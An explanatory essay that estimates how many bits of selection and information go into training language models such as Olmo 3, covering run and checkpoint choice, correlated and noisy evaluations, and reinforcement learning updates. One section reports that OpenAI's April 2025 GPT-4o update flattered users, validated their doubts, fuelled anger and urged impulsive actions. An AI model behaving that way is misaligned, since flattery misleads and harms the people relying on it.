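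Choosing among checkpoints matters more in these short stages because the last one isn't always the best. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* reports that the Allen Institute released seven checkpoints for an earlier model, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2 Instruct. A developer who compared all seven would add 2.8 bits of selection.

The table sets these counts side by side. Its last row comes from OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, described below.

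| Stage | Candidates | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention designs for SmolLM3, small models | 6 | 2.6 | Reported |
| Step Law settings for one model size | 120 | 6.9 | Reported |
| Maths data for Olmo 3, 5 of 25 sources | 53,130 possible sets | 15.7 | Calculated from reported counts |
| Pretraining, Olmo 3 32B | 1 | 0 | Reported |
| Pretraining, SmolLM3 | 2 attempts | at most 1 | Reported |
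| Midtraining, Olmo 3 32B | 3, with the merged model | 1.6 | Estimate |
| Long-document training, Olmo 3 32B | 1 | 0 | Reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 32B | 4 | 2 | Reported |
| DPO, Olmo 3 32B | 4 to 8 | 2 to 3 | Estimate |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 32B | 2 to 8 | 1 to 3 | Estimate |
| Checkpoints within one late stage | 7 | 2.8 | Estimate from released checkpoints |
| Release of a GPT-4o update | 10 to 100 | 3.3 to 6.6 | Estimate |

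Each full-size stage of Olmo 3 started from the winner of the stage before, so the bits from each stage add up. Selection in midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning comes to between 6.6 and 9.6 bits, from 14 to 24 full-size runs. Choosing one winner from all those runs at once would give less than 5 bits. If the Allen Institute also chose among seven checkpoints in each of the last three stages, the total would be between 15 and 18 bits.

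These totals limit how likely a released model is to have a rare trait. Suppose one unselected model in a million would have the trait. With 9.6 bits of selection, the probability that the released model has it is below 0.1%. Modest choices that build on each other can add up to 18 bits, which raises the limit to 26%. The probability would approach that limit only if the scores at every stage favoured the trait and checkpoints from the same run differed in it. Checkpoints saved a few dozen steps apart are unlikely to differ in this way.

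Companies with more computing power probably run wider sweeps than the Allen Institute. The estimates are fairly robust to this because they are logarithmic. Ten times as many candidates would add only 3.3 bits in one stage, or 13 bits across all four. Adding stages or starting more rounds from earlier winners would have a larger effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Few companies describe how they choose which version of a model to release, though OpenAI gave two accounts of one such choice after it went wrong. Some companies also test private variants on public leaderboards.

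In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, developers often test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April adjustments concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

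The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers created many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. The engineers narrowed these down to "a handful" with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests, which show different versions to different people and compare the results. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

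OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks before any user sees it, generally looked fine, including those of behaviour. It also reported that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it.

The warnings came from people who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI has experienced staff do this before a launch, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone complained that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms.

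The two sources differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to launch the update, which had good scores, despite its testers' impressions.

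The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, known internally as GG, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then.

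Neither OpenAI nor the Times gives the exact number of versions. If "many" means between 10 and 100, choosing HH exerted between 3.3 and 6.6 bits of selection. If "a handful" means five, the A/B tests accounted for 2.3 of those bits and the earlier evaluations for the rest, between 1 and 4.3. The option of keeping GG adds one candidate, which hardly changes the total.

So few bits can't explain the flattery on their own. If only one version in 10,000 had flattered users as much as HH did, a choice among 100 versions would have had at most a 1% chance of picking one. The tendency was probably common among the candidates. OpenAI's later findings support this. The company believes that the training changes, including the new reward from user ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. GG, which did not include the April changes, had a milder form of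 the same problem, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic.

Much of the flattery therefore seems to have come from the gradient updates, and the selection that followed did not remove it. The new reward had pushed the model towards answers that users rated highly, and the A/B tests measured much the same thing, whether users liked the result, so they were poorly suited to catching the flattery. Comparing a hundred more versions in a larger A/B test would have added bits of selection in the same direction.

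The testers' judgement was a more independent signal, and acting on it would have taken one yes-or-no decision. Rejecting HH would have kept it from the public but left GG in place, which also flattered users, though less. To release a model without this problem, OpenAI needed a candidate that lacked it and a test that could identify that candidate. The company has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good.

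## How many of those candidates are really different?

The totals for Olmo 3 count every run and checkpoint as a separate draw from the base distribution. In practice, candidates are often similar, so the raw count usually overstates how much a selection achieves. Two neighbouring checkpoints from a long run are almost the same model. Many settings in a sweep also score nearly the same, as four of the six attention designs for SmolLM3 did, and choosing among them by score is mostly choosing by chance.

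Developers also stop unpromising runs early. Suppose a developer starts 64 runs and stops the worse half after a tenth of the training. If the early scores predict the final ones perfectly, the best run is never stopped, and the developer still gets 6 bits of selection for little more than half the compute. If the early scores predict nothing, the stopped runs are a random half, so the winner is the best of only 32, or 5 bits. Real early scores are partly predictive, which puts the selection between 5 and 6 bits.

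### Correlated scores

The correlation between two candidates, written ρ, measures how closely their scores would move together if the developer repeated the whole procedure many times. It is 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for scores that always rise and fall together. In the simplest case, all *n* scores follow the same normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), a paper in probability theory, writes such variables as the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

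score of candidate *i* = √ρ · (shared part) + √(1−ρ) · (individual part of candidate *i*)

Here the score is in standard deviations from the mean, and all the parts are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. For checkpoints from one run, the shared part is whatever makes the whole run good or bad, such as its initial weights. Every candidate has the same shared part, so choosing between them can't improve it. Selection works only on the individual parts, which have a smaller spread:

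expected gain = √(1−ρ) · (expected gain from *n* independent candidates)

The best of ten independent candidates gains 1.54 standard deviations on average. If the candidates are checkpoints whose scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, that gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), or 0.316, which leaves 0.49. Picking the better of two independent runs gains 0.56, so choosing among the ten checkpoints exerts less than 1 bit of selection, rather than the 3.3 bits it would exert if they were independent.

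The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would give the same gain as the correlated ones. Its logarithm gives the effective bits.

| Candidates | Correlation | Expected gain (in σ) | Effective number | Raw bits | Effective bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.49 | fewer than 2 | 3.3 | less than 1 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1.66 | about 13 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 0.74 | about 2.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
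| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.03 | about 4 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 3.44 | about 2,000 | 19.9 | 11.0 |

For large *n*, the gain grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), so multiplying it by √(1−ρ) multiplies the number of bits by about 1−ρ. This rule of thumb gives 10 bits for the last row, where the more exact figure is 11.

Equal correlation is a poor assumption when the candidates fall into groups. If checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of 0.9 and checkpoints from different runs are uncorrelated, the best of the 640 models in the earlier example (64 runs with 10 checkpoints each) gains about 2.75 standard deviations, as much as the best of 200 independent candidates. That is 7.6 bits, compared with 6 for the runs alone and 9.3 for the raw count. The checkpoints add more bits here than in a single run because the best model is already far out in the tail, where even a small further gain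 would take many more independent runs.

### The number of trials behind a backtest

Researchers in finance faced this problem before AI developers did. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices, and an analyst can run thousands of them and report only the best. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a correction for the number of trials. The more strategies an analyst has tried, the higher the best one's Sharpe ratio must be to be convincing.

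The correction requires the number of independent trials, which is usually smaller than the number of backtests. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, estimated it by grouping similar strategies and counting the groups. Their algorithm converts the correlation ρ between each pair of strategies' returns into a distance, √((1−ρ)/2), which is smaller for more similar strategies. It then tries different numbers of groups and keeps the grouping with the most clearly separated groups. In simulations with 20 to 160 strategies, the algorithm often found the correct number. López de Prado and Lewis objected to assuming one constant correlation between all strategies, because variants of the same strategy resemble each other much more than they resemble variants of another.

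*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used a grouping method of this kind to reduce 2,304 trials to 9 independent ones, which lowers the selection from 11.2 bits to 3.2.

AI systems that generate their own candidates also repeat themselves. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models propose about 100 trading strategies per search, one after another, with feedback on the results. In the main runs, about 62% of GPT-4.1's strategies and 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's were near-duplicates of an earlier one, with returns correlated at 0.95 or higher. Overall, a hundred strategies amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones, or 2.6 to 3 bits of selection instead of 6.6.

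A second estimate, the Kish size, gave typical values of 20 to 25 in the same runs. Its formula uses the average correlation between pairs, ρ̄:

Kish size = *N* / (1 + (*N*−1)·ρ̄)

The Kish size is the number of independent candidates whose average would be equally reliable. It can be much smaller than the number whose best would be equally good. For 64 candidates with a correlation of 0.5, the Kish size is about 2, but picking the best gains as much as picking the best of 13 independent candidates. The "effective number" in a published study may therefore need to be interpreted differently from the one in the table above. The choice of method matters less on a logarithmic scale, where Gençay's two estimates differ by at most about 2 bits.

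An effective number is also easy to manipulate. Gençay's system accepted a strategy only if its score was higher than luck alone would produce in a search of the same size. Gençay calculated this threshold from the raw count of candidates, because a search could have lowered a threshold based on the effective number by adding near-copies of earlier strategies.

### Noise in the evaluation

Even independent candidates yield less than the formulas suggest if the test is noisy. Suppose a score is the sum of a model's true quality and some unrelated noise, both normally distributed. A model that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, only *r* standard deviations above average in quality, where *r* is the correlation between score and quality. The same holds for the winner of a sweep:

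expected gain in quality = *r* · (expected gain in score)

Each gain is in standard deviations of its own quantity, and *r* is the square root of the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If half the variance is noise, *r* is √0.5, or 0.71. The best of 64 runs gains 2.34 standard deviations in score and therefore 1.66 in quality. With a perfect test, the developer would have needed only about 13 runs for that gain, so the noise has reduced 6 bits of selection to 3.7. (A later section covers how far the winner's score overstates its quality.)

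If the noise comes from having too few test questions, adding questions can help more than adding runs. Doubling the number of questions halves the noise variance and raises the gain in quality from 1.66 to 1.91 standard deviations. Doubling the number of runs to 128 raises it to only 1.83 and takes much more compute.

Noise and correlation together reduce the gain from selection more than either does alone. If the noise in the ten checkpoints' scores is as large as the real differences between them, the gain falls from 0.49 standard deviations to 0.34.

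Nearly all of the variation in scores between seeds can be noise. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times with identical settings and different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

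Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about one-twentieth of the variance in test scores. That makes *r* about 0.22, so picking the best of 64 seeds would raise true accuracy by about 0.52 standard deviations, less than picking the better of two seeds with a perfect test. If the image classifier that Lourie, He and Cho retrained behaved like Jordan's, most of the 0.28-point improvement from picking the best of 64 seeds would be luck with the test images.

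Jordan found exceptions, with large real differences between seeds when training was too short or unstable, and when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One unstable case was fine-tuning the larger version of Google's language model BERT, which means training it further on a specific task. Rerunning that training and keeping the best result found a better model, whereas with the smaller version it would only have found one that happened to suit the test.

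### What a new seed changes

Differences between seeds matter most in behaviour the usual test does not cover. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of answers on average.

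McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences where a common shortcut fails: assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. When subject and object were swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A developer choosing by the standard test would have seen a spread of only 1.2 points.

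*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding that, among these 100 models, those that mostly avoid the shortcut and those that rely on it lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights. For this trait there are roughly only two kinds of candidate, so selecting the better kind with a targeted test would take few bits unless that kind is rare.

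In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but may behave differently elsewhere. They changed arbitrary details such as the seed, then ran "stress tests", which probe specific behaviours. Models that scored equally well on standard tests diverged on the stress tests in every field they examined, including image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records.

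D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a fault in the data that gives every model the same defect. Training more seeds won't remove a defect that all the candidates share, but if only some have it, a developer with the right stress test can select one that doesn't.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to models that generate text. It compared 50 complete pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was very similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and their loss spiked suddenly during training.

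The ten seeds had nearly the same accuracy, but they were far from copies of the same model, because their individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. Some of this disagreement probably comes from small models guessing, so larger ones may agree more.

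Models fine-tuned with different seeds can also differ in safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small chat models on ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of that gap is noise, since the models choose their words partly at random and the same model gave different results when retested.

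*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found even larger differences in a much bigger model, with 35 billion weights, fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, the model failed to give its final answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time. Yet all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, and at nearly the same length. The seeds are clearly different candidates when judged on the form of the answer, but effectively one candidate when judged on the choice of language. The effective number of candidates therefore depends on the trait, and a figure calculated from benchmark scores can be far too low for a trait the benchmark doesn't measure. This is why the limit on rare traits, *n*·*p*, has to use the raw count.

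In the same study, the differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. A developer who compares recipes with one seed each could therefore choose a lucky seed without knowing it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. There is still little evidence from large models because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, the cost of fine-tuning makes comparisons across several seeds rare.

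### Pass-or-fail gates

Some selection doesn't rank candidates at all. A gate is a test with a fixed pass mark that a model must reach before release. Its strength depends on the fraction *q* of candidates that would pass:

bits = −log₂ *q*

A gate that half of all candidates pass exerts 1 bit of selection, however many candidates the developer tries. Training 1,000 models and releasing one at random from the 500 or so that pass has the same effect as training one model after another until the first passes. Extra candidates only raise the chance that at least one passes, which is already 99.9% with ten independent candidates. To get the full 10 bits from 1,000 models, the developer would have to rank those that pass and keep the best.

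A gate that passes a fraction *q* of models can make a rare trait at most 1/*q* times as likely, but it can remove a trait entirely while exerting almost no selection. If one model in a hundred has a dangerous defect and the gate rejects exactly those models, 99% pass and the gate exerts 0.014 bits of selection.

When there are several gates, the total bits of selection depend on the fraction of candidates that pass all of them. When half the candidates pass each of ten gates, the gates exert 10 bits in total if their results are independent, but only 1 bit if the same half passes every time. If a tenth of the candidates pass all ten gates, the total is 3.3 bits.

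A strict threshold can still select poorly. A strategy passed Gençay's threshold in only 1 of 37 searches, which is about 5 bits of selection. When Gençay tested that strategy on later data, its Sharpe ratio was positive but not significantly different from zero.

Repeating a noisy test until a model passes makes a pass weaker evidence that the model is good. Suppose half of all candidates are good and pass 90% of the time, while the other half are bad and pass 20% of the time. With one attempt each, 82% of the models that pass are good. If the developer allows five attempts, a bad model has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and only 60% of the models that pass are good.

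## How much information do gradient updates put into a model?

Choices among full-size runs and checkpoints gave Olmo 3 at most about 18 bits of selection. The inner loop of gradient updates, which set the model's 32 billion weights, involved far more information, but the amount depends on what one counts. Published estimates measure three things: the information the training signal offers, the information the weights store, and the size of the smallest change that would produce the same behaviour.

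Suppose a developer fine-tunes an English-speaking chat model to reply in French, using 1,000 French answers of 300 tokens each. At a typical 1 bit per token, the answers contain 300,000 bits. The weights store only part of that, perhaps a general tendency to use French and a few phrases from particular answers. But the developer could have got much the same behaviour by adding "Answer in French." to every prompt, which is 17 characters, or 136 bits at 8 bits per character.

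### Bits per token in pretraining

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training text then supplies the actual one. If that token had a probability of *p*, it carries

bits = −log₂ *p*

A token with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a token with a probability of 1 carries none. The gradient updates reduce this same quantity, which is the loss expressed in bits.

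Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates how the information a model gains per token falls during training. GPT-4 uses about 100,000 different tokens, so each one can give an untrained model at most about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common the tokens are, the average drops to about 11 bits. The model then learns to predict much of the text from context, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of training.

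At 3 bits each, the 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining offered about 1.7 × 10¹³ bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) points out that this kind of total, the loss summed over the first pass through a dataset, is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to memorise that dataset.

To see why, imagine two computers with identical untrained models. The first uses its model's predictions to compress a batch of text, then sends the result. This takes about −log₂ *p* bits for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The second decompresses the batch with its own copy of the model. Both computers then train on the batch in exactly the same way, so their models stay identical, and they repeat the process with the next batch. At the end, the second computer has the whole dataset, and the first has sent only as many bits as the total loss.

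Many of those bits are of little use. Some tokens, such as a stranger's name, are unpredictable however good the model is. Ord's example of text with very limited value is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces the term epiplexity for the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A long string of random digits contains many bits in the usual sense but no structure that would help with anything else.

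### How much the weights can store

Random data is useful for measuring storage because a model can only predict it by memorising it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704. If a trained model could compress a sequence to 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404. As the dataset grew, the total stored by each model rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity.

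The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a parameter is any number that training can change, such as a weight. Models that used 16 bits of memory for each parameter stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory to 32 bits raised this only to 3.83. These figures are lower limits on capacity, since gradient updates may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

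The figure also varies between kinds of model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method, with random labels, to a different family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Olmo 3's 32 billion weights could store about 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits, less than 1% of the information in its pretraining text. Such a model can't memorise most of its text and does better by learning patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues saw this when they trained models on real text instead of random tokens. The models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. On larger datasets, they memorised less about individual passages and predicted new text better.

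Ord made a similar comparison for GPT-4 and got a much closer match, but the match is probably a coincidence. He assumed about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, and found about 3 bits of capacity per token, the same as the information each token offers. This calculation allows about 30 bits per parameter, which is roughly the memory a parameter occupies at high precision, not the information that training can put there. With 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity is less than 0.4 bits per token.

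### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to example answers, so every token carries information, whether or not it matters for the task. One worked solution to a maths problem might end with "so she has 5 left" and another with "5 apples remain". Both are correct, but the loss rewards the model for matching the exact wording of whichever one is in the dataset, and nothing in the example marks the number as more important than the phrasing.

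Thinking Machines Lab estimates the loss at around 1 bit per token for typical datasets, so an example of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 bits. This is enough to memorise the example. Learning a skill that carries over to new problems should take fewer bits, but how many fewer is an open question.

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used random sequences to measure how much adapters can hold. On a model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 bits when all the model's weights were trained.

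Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised a small language model's accuracy from 77% to about 95%. They compared how well the model compressed the answers it had trained on with how well it compressed the answers to new additions. After a correction for differences in difficulty, the adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, or about a tenth of a bit per example. This figure excludes whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, because that helps equally with training problems and new ones.

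The adapter stored much more when there was no general rule to learn. In a second task, Tan and colleagues put secret two-digit codes in the training data, so the model could answer questions about them only by memorizing them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes.

### At most one bit per attempt

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole answer and receives a single number, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If *p* is the probability of a pass, the reward carries on average

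bits per attempt = −*p*·log₂ *p* − (1−*p*)·log₂(1−*p*)

A pass/fail reward provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the model passes half the time, and none when the model always fails. If the model passes 1% of the time, a pass provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, so the average is 0.08 bits. Showing the model a correct answer that it would have given 1% of the time provides 6.6 bits every time.

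An answer may contain thousands of tokens, and the update that follows it can change every weight in the model, so it may seem that a single attempt must teach more than 1 bit. Thinking Machines Lab explains why it doesn't in policy gradient methods, which make answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. The update from one attempt is a product:

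*G* = *S* · *A*

*S* is the direction in which to change the weights so that the answer becomes more likely. *A* is the advantage, meaning how far the answer's reward lies above or below the average. The model and its own random choices determine *S*, so *S* contains no new information about which answers earn a reward. That information can enter only through *A*. By the data processing inequality, multiplying *A* by *S* can't add to it:

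I(*G*; reward rule | history) ≤ H(*A*)

The left side is the information the update gives about the reward rule beyond what earlier training revealed. H(*A*) is the entropy of the advantage, which is at most 1 bit if the advantage has only two possible values. Many developers calculate the average reward from several attempts at the same problem, which gives the advantage more possible values, but *k* pass-or-fail results still carry at most *k* bits in total.

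Other training methods could give a model more information from each attempt. A model that also learns to predict how its environment responds gets information from every observation, and a reward with many possible values can carry more than 1 bit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number would raise the maximum to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

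The ceiling also applies only to information about the reward, and the weights can store other information. If the model happens to produce an answer that earns a reward, the update reinforces the whole answer. Tan and colleagues repeated their addition experiment with reinforcement learning and reached about the same accuracy. The adapter stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, less than a third of the supervised figure. The model already got most of these additions right, so training had many chances to reinforce the correct answers.

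The model could only guess the secret codes, and reinforcement learning stored none of them. For one code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model made 1,536 attempts and guessed it correctly at most 10 times in any run.

Even many attempts provide few bits compared with pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab trained models on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store those bits. In the experiments, such adapters learned from rewards as well as full fine-tuning did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most 5.3 million bits.

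The gap between reinforcement learning and pretraining is widest per token. Ord estimated that reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and perhaps a million on the longest tasks. The reward therefore provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, or less than a millionth of a bit at a million tokens, compared with about 3 bits in pretraining. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure what it does learn.

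### Thirteen parameters

If rewards provide so little information, a very small update might be enough to store the useful part. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school maths word problems, and rewarded it only when its answer exactly matched the correct one.

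An ordinary LoRA adapter can't shrink to a handful of parameters, so they developed a method called TinyLoRA. It first finds the strongest directions in each frozen weight matrix *W*, usually two, with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The update can only recombine these directions, and it does so using a small matrix built from fixed random matrices *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. Training sets only the multipliers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on:

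*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the chosen directions and stay fixed. Many layers can share the same multipliers, so a change to the whole model can depend on only 13 numbers.

The experiment lends itself to all the counts at once:

- Reward offered: 7,500 problems × 4 attempts × 3 passes = 90,000 attempts, or at most 90,000 bits
- Size of the update: 13 parameters × 16 bits = 208 bits (26 bytes)
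- Selection by the outer loop: the best of 7 learning rates, or log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits

The first figure is too high, because each attempt gives less than 1 bit when the model usually passes. If 91% of the attempts passed, the rewards carried at most 0.44 bits each, or about 39,000 bits in total. The finished update can hold only 208 bits, whatever the exact total.

The third figure doesn't include the seeds, because Morris and colleagues averaged three seeds for each learning rate. The sweep took 21 runs for each update size. The 18 runs with the losing learning rates provided up to 1.6 million bits of reward to their own models, but they affected the reported result only through the 2.8-bit choice of learning rate. The count leaves out some other decisions the researchers made by comparing runs, such as how many directions to keep and how to share parameters between layers.

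Reinforcement learning brought the model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper gives two baselines for the untrained model. The text compares the results with a baseline of 76%, which makes the gains 15 percentage points for reinforcement learning and 7 for supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters. But a table gives 88.2% for this model, a figure taken from another study, and 76.0% for a smaller Qwen model. If the baseline is 88.2%, reinforcement learning gained only about 3 points and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The 8-point gap between the two methods is the safer finding because it doesn't depend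 on the baseline.

Supervised fine-tuning did worse even though it probably provided more information. If a worked solution has about 100 tokens at 1 bit each, the 7,500 solutions provide about 750,000 bits, over eight times the maximum from the rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest that the extra information is the problem, because the supervised model has to learn the wording of the solutions as well as the method to reduce its loss, and 13 parameters can't store both. With rewards, the effects of answer features unrelated to success tend to cancel out over repeated attempts.

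The paper also suggests that Qwen may already have had the necessary mathematical knowledge, and that the 13 numbers only changed its style, for example by making it write longer answers. It may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama, a model family from Meta, barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% with 500. All the tests were on mathematics, so other skills may need larger updates.

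### How small a change is enough

The 208 bits are an upper limit on the smallest sufficient change, because a shorter description might give the same accuracy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) compressed TinyLoRA updates further by allowing each parameter only five values, or 2.3 bits. The researchers first trained a large adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. On four kinds of task, the tiny adapter kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy, and its update was about 14,800 times more compressible on average.

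Zhu and colleagues wanted short updates because shorter updates allow stronger mathematical guarantees about a model's accuracy on new problems. The guarantee depends on the length of the final update, not on how much information the search for it used. At 2.3 bits each, 13 parameters would take about 30 bits, but nobody has shown that the GSM8K result would hold at that precision. Morris and colleagues found that very small updates of a given total size worked better with fewer, more precise parameters than with more, less precise ones.

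An update to the weights is only one way to change a model's behaviour. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the shortest program they could find that uses a model's weights to reach a given score. The program might supply a prompt, a few training examples or an adapter. Its length included its code and compressed data, but not standard software libraries.

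A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The enlarged GSM8K training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used contains about 30 million bits, nearly 7,000 times as many as the program. The 208-bit figure for the Qwen update is smaller, but it excludes the code that applies the update, and Qwen had already learned to follow instructions.

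The pretrained 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 needed a longer program, of about 5 million bits, to reach its best score of 67.6%. After the later stages of training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Those stages had apparently put into the weights much of what a program would otherwise have to supply, though their training data also included GSM8K problems. All of these lengths are upper limits, since no general method can find the shortest program.

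### From trillions of bits to fewer than twenty

The table compares these figures with those for the outer loop, but a bit in one row may not have the same effect as a bit in another. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reward bits bear directly on the task, while most pretraining bits only help predict text.

| Process | What the figure measures | Bits |
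|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Olmo 3 32B | Offered by the text | about 10¹³ |
| Pretraining, Olmo 3 32B | Capacity of the weights | about 10¹¹ |
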